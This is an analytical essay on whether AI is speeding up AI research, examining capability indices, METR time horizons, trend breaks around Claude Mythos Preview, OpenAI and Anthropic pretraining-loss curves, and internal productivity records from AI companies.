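A trial that gives AI agents to a few researchers can correctly measure how many more experiments they run, but greatly overestimate the increase if everyone had agents, because all the researchers share the same compute. In a hypothetical laboratory, 100 researchers each use one unit of compute, and 150 units are available. The company gives five of them agents that can run ten times as many experiments. Those five now use 50 units and the other 95 researchers use 95, which is within the limit, so the trial finds a tenfold increase. The company then gives agents to all 100 researchers. A tenfold increase for everyone would take 1,000 units, but the laboratory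 still has 150, so each researcher can run only one and a half times as many experiments as before.

An experiment that varied both AI access and compute could expose this. METR has said that comparing people with and without AI on an optimisation problem would be very informative, and the design could be extended to include compute. A company would give many teams the same problem, such as reducing the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. It would randomly assign each team either a standard allowance of AI agents or enough to multiply its research labour by ten, and either standard or tenfold compute for experiments. The compute for running the agents would come from a separate budget. Every team would have AI, which avoids METR's recruitment problem, and the company would choose the task, so participants could not hold back tasks that suit AI best.

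What matters is whether extra AI labour helps more when compute is plentiful. With equal weights on labour and compute in Whitfill and Wu's formula, multiplying labour by ten would multiply research input as follows:

| Compute for experiments | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Tenfold | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

If σ is below 1, the extra labour is worth more to teams with plenty of compute, because the other teams can't test most of their ideas. If σ is above 1, it is worth more to teams with little compute, because labour can substitute for much of the compute they lack. Diminishing returns to research input would make the measured gains smaller but wouldn't change which group gained more.

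The experiment would be expensive but not impractically large. If the progress made by teams with the same resources typically differed by a factor of two, about a dozen teams in each of the four groups would usually be enough to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1. The company would also need to test the winning methods on a much larger model to see whether they work at that scale.

To measure feedback, the company would have to repeat the experiment with each new model, because the teams in a single experiment would all be using the same generation of AI. It would need to keep compute and the number of agents fixed and choose problems of similar difficulty. It could then see how much more research each generation adds than the one before, and compare that with how much harder the research has become.

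## Capability indices and time horizons over time

Until a company runs an experiment like that and publishes the results, outsiders have to judge the pace of AI progress mostly from how well the models perform. They usually rely on Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizon. Both began to rise faster in 2024, when AI could do little research of its own, so a faster rise alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own development.

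### Building an index from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long. Early models score close to zero on a hard one, and later models score close to 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI gets round this by combining many benchmarks with a method from educational testing. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α:

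score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D). The slope (α) determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together, choosing the values that best fit the recorded scores. The data cover about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but most models were tested on only a minority of the benchmarks (Lewis 2026, *General capability*).

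The method can compare models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both have a slope of 1. On the easy one, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 88%, which puts the newer model 2 units ahead. On the hard one, the newer model scores 12% and the latest model scores 50%, which puts the latest model another 2 units ahead. The latest model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one.

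The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI currently sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but it once gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. So it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though a steady gain in points per year is meaningful if the method's assumptions hold.

### Fitting a time horizon

At METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring difficulty in human time instead, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve very like Epoch AI's, with h for the agent's horizon and t for the human time:

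chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

The chance of success is 50% when the task length t equals the horizon h. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and the curve gives it a 65% chance on one-hour tasks. The same curve gives it a 35% chance on four-hour tasks and an 80% chance on tasks of about 25 minutes, which is its 80% horizon.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish faster than people. The chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who take longer than someone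 who knows the project. METR therefore warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's day of work.

### Straight lines against accelerating curves

People who expect an acceleration can easily see one in a chart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests for one by comparing predictions on four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A straight line on any of these represents steady progress.

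Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated. This penalises curves that fit the past closely but predict badly. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

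Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Separate straight lines for ordinary models and reasoning models gave the best predictions, better than a single line for all models. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

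That pair of lines had an advantage because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had arrived and were good. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well. The test therefore supports a faster pace since 2024, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up once and then continued steadily or is still accelerating, as an intelligence explosion would require.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by automatically checking their answers and rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the difference is consistent with a new training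 method speeding up progress mainly on the tasks that suit it.

### A shorter doubling time

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Later estimates of the doubling time are much shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate figures for 2024 and the first part of 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written soon afterwards, put the new pace at about tenfold a year.

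METR updated its results again in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week.

| Models covered | Doubling time | Estimate |
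|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | METR, March 2025 |
| 2024 | 6 months | Greenblatt, August 2025 |
| Early to mid-2025 | 4.5 months | Greenblatt, August 2025 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | METR's larger task set, January 2026 |
| 2025 only | 3 months | METR's larger task set, January 2026 |
| Frontier models to late 2026 | 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 |

In the last two rows, the doubling time is about the same in November as in January. If AI systems doing AI research had kept accelerating progress on this measure during 2026, the doubling time should have kept shrinking, so this is mild evidence against a continuing acceleration. It is only mild because the estimates cover overlapping groups of models and use different tasks, and because a model released in the autumn reflects research done months earlier.

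The figures also count against the expectation that growth would slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the faster growth to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers. Once that training took up a large share of compute, it would no longer be able to grow much faster than total compute. The best guess there was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to a doubling every seven months. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, though the forecast period has another year to run.

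### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," in a comment quoted by Understanding AI. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

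Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has fewer long tasks and more often has to guess how long people would take on them. With so few tasks near the limit of what models can do, statistical details start to affect the results. METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, and correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less.

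The measured growth in time horizons also depends on the success rate chosen. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 2.5-fold, from 293 to 719 minutes, while the 80% horizon grew only about 1.4-fold. The two had previously risen together. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggested that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, and pointed out that some METR staff thought so too.

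Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertain human times and for people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

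Adding more long tasks won't show how far the results apply to work without a clear score. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons that OpenAI and Google estimated from real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap has been widening.

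### Mythos Preview: a jump or a new slope?

Even with perfect measurements, a model that scores far above the trend could mark either a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public, shows how hard it is to tell the two apart at first.

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, using internal as well as public benchmarks. On its graph, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161 in April. At the earlier rate of roughly 15.5 points a year, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months. Anthropic's estimate of how much the slope had increased depended heavily on where it placed the break in the trend. The ratio was 1.9 with the break at Opus 4.5, for a new slope of 28.8 points a year, and 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6, for a new slope of 67.4.

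A jump produces this kind of sensitivity, because the same extra points look like a steeper slope over a shorter period. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. In one case it jumps by 5 points and then continues at 15 a year. In the other there is no jump, but the slope doubles. The average gain since the break, in points per year, would be:

| Time since the break | One jump of 5 points | Slope doubles |
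|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 45 | 30 |
| 6 months | 25 | 30 |
| 1 year | 20 | 30 |
| 2 years | 17.5 | 30 |

After two months, the jump looks like the more dramatic acceleration. Only later models show that it wasn't one.

By November there were more models to look at, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the acceleration since October 2025 at 1.9-fold. A LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump alone didn't fit, but a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. This depends on a guess about which of the unnamed models on the graph belong to the Mythos family, and a line with two adjustments will nearly always fit better than a line with one. The reading is still reasonable, and it would mean that part of the apparent 1.9-fold acceleration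 was a one-time jump.

Model size is a good candidate for the cause of the jump. Leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier of models, larger than Opus. Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which scored about where the old trend predicted. If a general improvement in Anthropic's research had caused the jump, Opus 4.7 would probably have gained from it too, unless the improvement came too late to be used in both models.

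A moderately bigger training run could also explain the 8-point gain. The old trend accounts for about 2.6 points. The other 5.4 would take about 2.3 times as much effective compute as the trend implied, using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling. That figure comes from Epoch AI's index, so it is only a rough guide to Anthropic's. Greenblatt has speculated that Anthropic used around 10^27 FLOP, which is close to the long-run trend for the industry's largest runs but could still have been well above Anthropic's own trend.

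Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out because outsiders can't see the internal benchmarks. Companies can tune to public measures too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that time horizons in an important range rested on few tasks, in areas where companies train their models. However, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. This makes it less likely that the gain existed only in the index, but these were also Anthropic's own tests. METR couldn't measure the size of the jump because its tasks were too short.

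Of the possible explanations, AI help would matter most for recursive self-improvement, but it has the least support. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance," though it admitted it could not publish the details others would need to check this. On the available evidence, a larger model and some human discoveries seem enough to explain Mythos Preview. AI help is a more plausible cause of the steeper slope afterwards, once Anthropic's researchers had Mythos to work with.

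### Does "acceleration" depend on the scale?

All of this assumes that a gain of 10 points means the same thing anywhere on the index. In an August 2026 essay written with support from Forethought, Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but benchmark scores show only which of two models is better, not how much better. If the amount of capability a point represents can vary along the index, a straight trend line may hide an acceleration, and a bend may come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress.

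Epoch AI's formula assumes that its units are equal. For benchmarks with the same slope, it treats a rise in score from 12% to 50% as equal to a rise from 50% to 88%. Other formulas fit the data about equally well. Lewis thinks the choice of formula makes little difference to the overall picture and is more worried about changes in the benchmarks. From 2024, researchers released many benchmarks focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies released models built for those tasks. These benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones on average, so they separate similar models more sharply. A faster rise in the index could partly result from testing models built for reasoning on these new benchmarks.

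METR's chart may have a similar problem. Its shortest tasks are single software actions, while longer ones require many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 98% to 99%, its score on single actions barely changes, but its chance of completing 50 actions without a mistake rises from 36% to 61%. Steady improvement could therefore look faster once models reach the longer tasks, and Lewis finds that the trend steepens at about that point. If METR's chart does have this problem, the two measures don't independently confirm an acceleration in 2024, because the same distortion could have produced it in both. WeirdML, which didn't change its tasks in this way, showed no acceleration.

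Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". Benchmarks might have become sharper while progress really did speed up, and the method is supposed to correct for differences in slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers some direct evidence on METR's scale by letting the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Steady improvement would therefore have made horizons grow quickly through that range and then more slowly. But the best models were already past it by March 2025, with horizons of around 50 minutes, and horizons have grown faster since then. Fithian's correction makes the recent growth more impressive. It still measures difficulty by success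 on METR's tasks, though, so it can't show that the same growth holds for AI research in general.

The best reply to Lewis is that the intelligence-explosion hypothesis doesn't need a capability scale with equal units. Its software version is about how quickly algorithmic efficiency doubles, and each doubling halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, whatever that level is. Lewis accepts that efficiency can be compared in this way but denies that ten times the efficiency means ten times the capability. The objection is a bigger problem for calculations that need every index point to be worth the same, such as Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% more research productivity per point.

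Comparisons over the same range of scores also hold however the scale is stretched or squeezed. If one company's models take 12 months to go from 140 to 150 and another's take six, the second company moved faster over that range, though it may only have been copying the first, which is usually easier than leading. Measuring pretraining loss on a fixed body of text avoids the problem of changing benchmarks, but equal falls in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in capability either.

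### What a trend break says about its cause

A well-measured trend break shows roughly when something changed and on which kinds of task. The date can rule out some causes. AI assistance is an unlikely cause of the 2024 acceleration, since even the tools of early 2025 slowed experienced developers down in METR's trial. But the date can't be used to distinguish causes that arrived together. Epoch AI notes that companies began using more compute to run models, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to reason before answering, all within a few months.

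The 2024 break also makes later ones less surprising. If people can make progress two to three times faster by finding a new way to train models, another such break is weaker evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. In the earlier worked example, the slope had a 20% chance of doubling if progress simply tracks compute and data. After the 2024 break, 40% seems at least as reasonable, which would halve the likelihood ratio in favour of an explosion from 3.5 to 1.75.

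A break in the trend would be better evidence of AI's contribution if it came one model generation after a company handed much more of its research to AI, and if rivals with similar compute but less automation didn't also speed up. Checking this requires records of the compute, data, staff and AI labour that went into the models before and after the break, which a chart of their scores doesn't contain.

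## The fall in pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning and other later training. Anthropic followed in December. OpenAI's record shows a much sharper break in trend than any capability index. Faster AI-driven research would produce a break like this, but so would a company's recovery from a long delay.

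### Predicting the next word

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across an enormous amount of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The loss is 2.3 if the probability was 10%, 1.6 if it was 20%, and zero if it was 100%. The pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average loss over every token in a text.

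OpenAI measures loss on code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. This gain understates the progress on harder tokens, because much of any program is easy to predict. Even a weak model can guess a closing bracket, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from tokens that depend on what the program is for.

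OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks pretraining loss, though a simple measure, captures something basic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he points out that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more compute, data and parameters, a finding that the podcast CoRecursive credits to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. For compute, the simplest version is

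L = k × C^(−α)

Here L is loss, C is training compute, k is a constant and α determines how quickly loss falls as compute grows. If α is 0.05, which is typical of early estimates for language models, multiplying compute by ten cuts loss by about 11%. A loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.89 with ten times the compute, 0.79 with a hundred times and 0.71 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers loss by slightly less than the one before.

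If compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss curve should flatten slowly. Better algorithms and data can also lower loss, and economists treat them as equivalent to extra compute.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI's pretraining loss, by contrast, began to fall faster in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR with Tom Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two joined straight lines to data from 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code, with the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

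The sevenfold figure is imprecise because so few models came after the break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR's estimates range from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how METR fits the trend.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. Some of the fall since early 2026 therefore only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached.

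A measurement problem could account for part of the curve's shape. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a passage has a total loss of 910 and the old tokenizer divides it into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.91. If the new one divides it into 950, the average rises to 0.96, even though the model predicts the passage just as well. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If so, progress before 2026 was faster than the chart shows, and the break is smaller than it appears.

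Toby Ord also suspects that the shape is an artefact, partly because recent models train on more code, which would improve their predictions of OpenAI's code without necessarily making them better at anything else. Vladimir Ivanov checked this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring open-weight models' loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to his results. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, but OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of those models did.

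### Converting loss into effective compute

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much faster OpenAI's pretraining improved. Reducing loss from L₁ to L₂ takes (L₁/L₂)^(1/α) times as much effective compute. Suppose loss was 0.90 at the break. METR's earlier slope would take it to 0.878 in a year, and the later slope to 0.744. The yearly growth in effective compute would be:

| Assumption | Before the break | After the break |
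|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 1.6-fold | 45-fold |
| α = 0.1 | 1.3-fold | 6.7-fold |
| α = 0.15, with a floor of 0.4 | 1.3-fold | 12-fold |

The last row includes a floor on the loss, because there are tokens no model could predict, such as an arbitrary name a programmer chose. The law then applies only to the part of the loss above that floor. OpenAI hasn't published its scaling curve, so any of these rows could be wrong.

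In all three rows, growth before the break is far below the 13.5-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply for the industry. Growth after the break ranges from half that rate to a little over three times it, so the slow period looks at least as unusual as the fast one. Growth was slow partly because OpenAI was putting more of its effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

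Growth over the whole period doesn't look fast either. Loss fell from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 in about three and a half years. With α at 0.05, that required about 37 times as much effective compute, which is growth of only 2.8-fold a year, and the other two rows give lower rates. An α of about 0.02 would make growth over the whole period look more normal, but it would also imply growth of more than 10,000-fold a year since the break. It seems more likely that OpenAI's pretraining fell behind and then recovered.

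### Delayed runs and stored research

LessWrong user gw (2026) makes this case in more detail in *gw's Shortform*, starting from the widespread view that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. During those two years, OpenAI had also acquired far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it fixed its pretraining problem, it could apply all the accumulated research and train on much more compute.

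The timing is consistent with a few successive increases in scale, perhaps overlapping. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, while outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months. The news aggregator gentic.news identifies Spud as probably GPT-5.5. It reports that the model had a new architecture and data mix, and that OpenAI stopped work on its video generator, Sora, to free compute for it.

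Research that OpenAI accumulated during a period of small training runs could also have produced an unusually large gain when the company scaled up, because some algorithms help more in bigger runs. If OpenAI had developed several such algorithms, it would have gotten most of their benefit all at once.

gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly right, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis. That seems fair. Every part of the account involves ordinary human research and ordinary growth in compute, and together they could produce a break of about the right size at about the right time.

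Bigger training runs might explain the break without any stored research. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. Their data end before the break and measure benchmark performance rather than pretraining loss, so the finding makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't test it. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. If compute alone explained the break, the models from before and after it would lie on a single smooth curve.

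AI assistance is a poor explanation for the start of the break. Models released in February 2026 depended on research and training from 2025, and dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in results. To cause the break, AI agents would have needed to speed up OpenAI's pretraining research by about autumn 2025. They could more easily have contributed to models released later in 2026, and the catch-up account doesn't rule that out.

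### What the next models should show

The accounts differ on what should happen after the backlog runs out. If OpenAI was catching up, loss should go back to falling at roughly its long-run rate, which was about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. The rate wouldn't return to 0.022, because the failed attempts to scale up had held that figure down.

If compute alone caused the break, loss should keep falling quickly only while OpenAI keeps making much larger training runs. Training a model with the new algorithms but the previous model's compute, as Davidson proposes, would then show little improvement. If the break was instead a catch-up, in which OpenAI applied stored research, the same test would show a large gain for the first models and smaller gains later, once OpenAI had used up that research.

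If AI is accelerating progress, one model after another should show large gains at the old level of compute. Even keeping the post-break slope would be impressive, because under the scaling law each equal reduction in loss requires a larger multiple of effective compute than the last. With α at 0.05, staying on that slope requires multiplying effective compute by 45 in the first year and by about another 110 in the second. A straight line on OpenAI's chart would therefore mean that effective compute was growing at an increasing rate.

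The difference should be visible fairly soon. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the post-break rate, but would take nearly a year and a half at the long-run rate. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, so it has reason to report reaching that range. Its internal model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so at least one more fast step is likely. That step would also be consistent with catch-up, so the models after it will be better evidence.

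### Anthropic's curve

Another company's loss curve can help separate these explanations, because a backlog at OpenAI shouldn't affect Anthropic. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster during 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different text, so the levels aren't directly comparable.

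The company with the steadier record of pretraining had the smaller break, which is roughly what one would expect if catch-up explained most of OpenAI's break. But catch-up at OpenAI can't explain any acceleration at Anthropic. AI assistance could, and so could causes unrelated to AI research, such as bigger clusters or newer servers that made large models cheaper to run. Anthropic would need to publish the training compute behind each point before anyone could tell these causes apart.

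### What loss leaves out

Both companies published their curves as part of a debate about slowing AI development. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

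One of these drawbacks also matters for measuring acceleration. Techkoll reports Kaplan's argument that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities, including on Epoch AI's index, with almost no change in loss. For example, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 both date from the years when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147, which is 17 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rival from the same year as GPT-4o. Reasoning before answering improves a model's answers but not its loss, because loss measures only how well the base model predicts the next token.

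Ivanov estimated how much AI progress isn't reflected in lower pretraining loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each finished model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss.

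Ivanov isn't sure this applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a cap on loss would at most halve the rate of progress. For the same reason, a feedback loop that worked mainly through better reinforcement learning could accelerate without any break in the pretraining loss trend.

A company could also make its models look less capable than they are by raising their loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could otherwise be as capable as its developers liked. This would matter if a limit were based on loss, because companies would then have a reason to report high figures.

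### Why the capability indices did not break

If base models improved much faster in 2026, the finished models should have improved faster too. But Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's index, the MCI, has a trend break at the same time as the one in OpenAI's loss.

The size of the puzzle depends on the scaling exponent, α. At Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 index points per doubling of effective compute, an α of 0.05 implies that pretraining added about 3 points a year before the break and 25 after it. The index's long-run trend is about 16.6 points a year, so pretraining alone should have pushed it well above trend. An α of 0.1 implies that pretraining added about 2 points a year before the break and 12 after it. The index could then stay on trend only if yearly gains from everything else fell from about 15 points to 4.

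In a research note on 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason for such a shift. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. If a company trains it to use them better, its benchmark scores rise while its base model's loss hardly changes. Models can use output tokens flexibly on both indices, so the indices measure the two kinds of progress together.

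This could explain OpenAI's whole record. From 2024 to 2025, its models learned to reason at length, and its index scores rose while loss was almost flat. In 2026, its base models improved quickly and the gains from reasoning may have slowed. Together, these changes could look like a steady trend. Some support for this comes from gentic.news, which describes Spud as focusing on better pretraining instead of heavy use of compute when answering.

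The explanation is only a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. It also requires a coincidence, because one source of progress has to slow down by about as much as the other speeds up. A company's moving researchers and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining might produce something like that, but the slowdown and speedup wouldn't have to be about equal.

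One simpler possibility, which dprkay suggests, is that indices tend towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, or because companies train models in response to the benchmarks. The indices are also noisy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's best score rose from 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. A moderate acceleration could remain hidden for several months, though one of 25 extra points a year probably could not.

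Breaks at different companies can also offset one another in an index of the whole frontier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI during that faster period, so the frontier didn't speed up a second time. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration was the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had already made. If so, breaks in both capabilities and loss have come from companies adopting known methods at different times.

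Someone could test METR's explanation fairly easily by giving OpenAI's models from 2023 onwards the same problems under a strict token limit. If the explanation is right, scores should improve slowly until early 2026 and then much faster. If scores improve steadily instead, OpenAI's loss on its own code is probably a poor guide to what its models can do.

The test would also show whether better base models need fewer tokens to reach the same score. Such a reduction would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but an index that allows flexible token use does not measure it.

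## Measurements and surveys from inside AI companies

Benchmarks and loss curves measure finished models, so they can't show how much AI contributed to building them. Only the companies have records of that. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing some of theirs, and Anthropic let METR examine many more. These records are the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research, but the companies decide how much of it outsiders see.

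### Code, experiments and agent hours

Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic didn't save four years of labour, because it probably wouldn't have assigned anyone to do it.

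Anthropic also measures its models on work that is closer to research. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The improvement is large, but the task has a clear score, and agents were already known to be good at such tasks.

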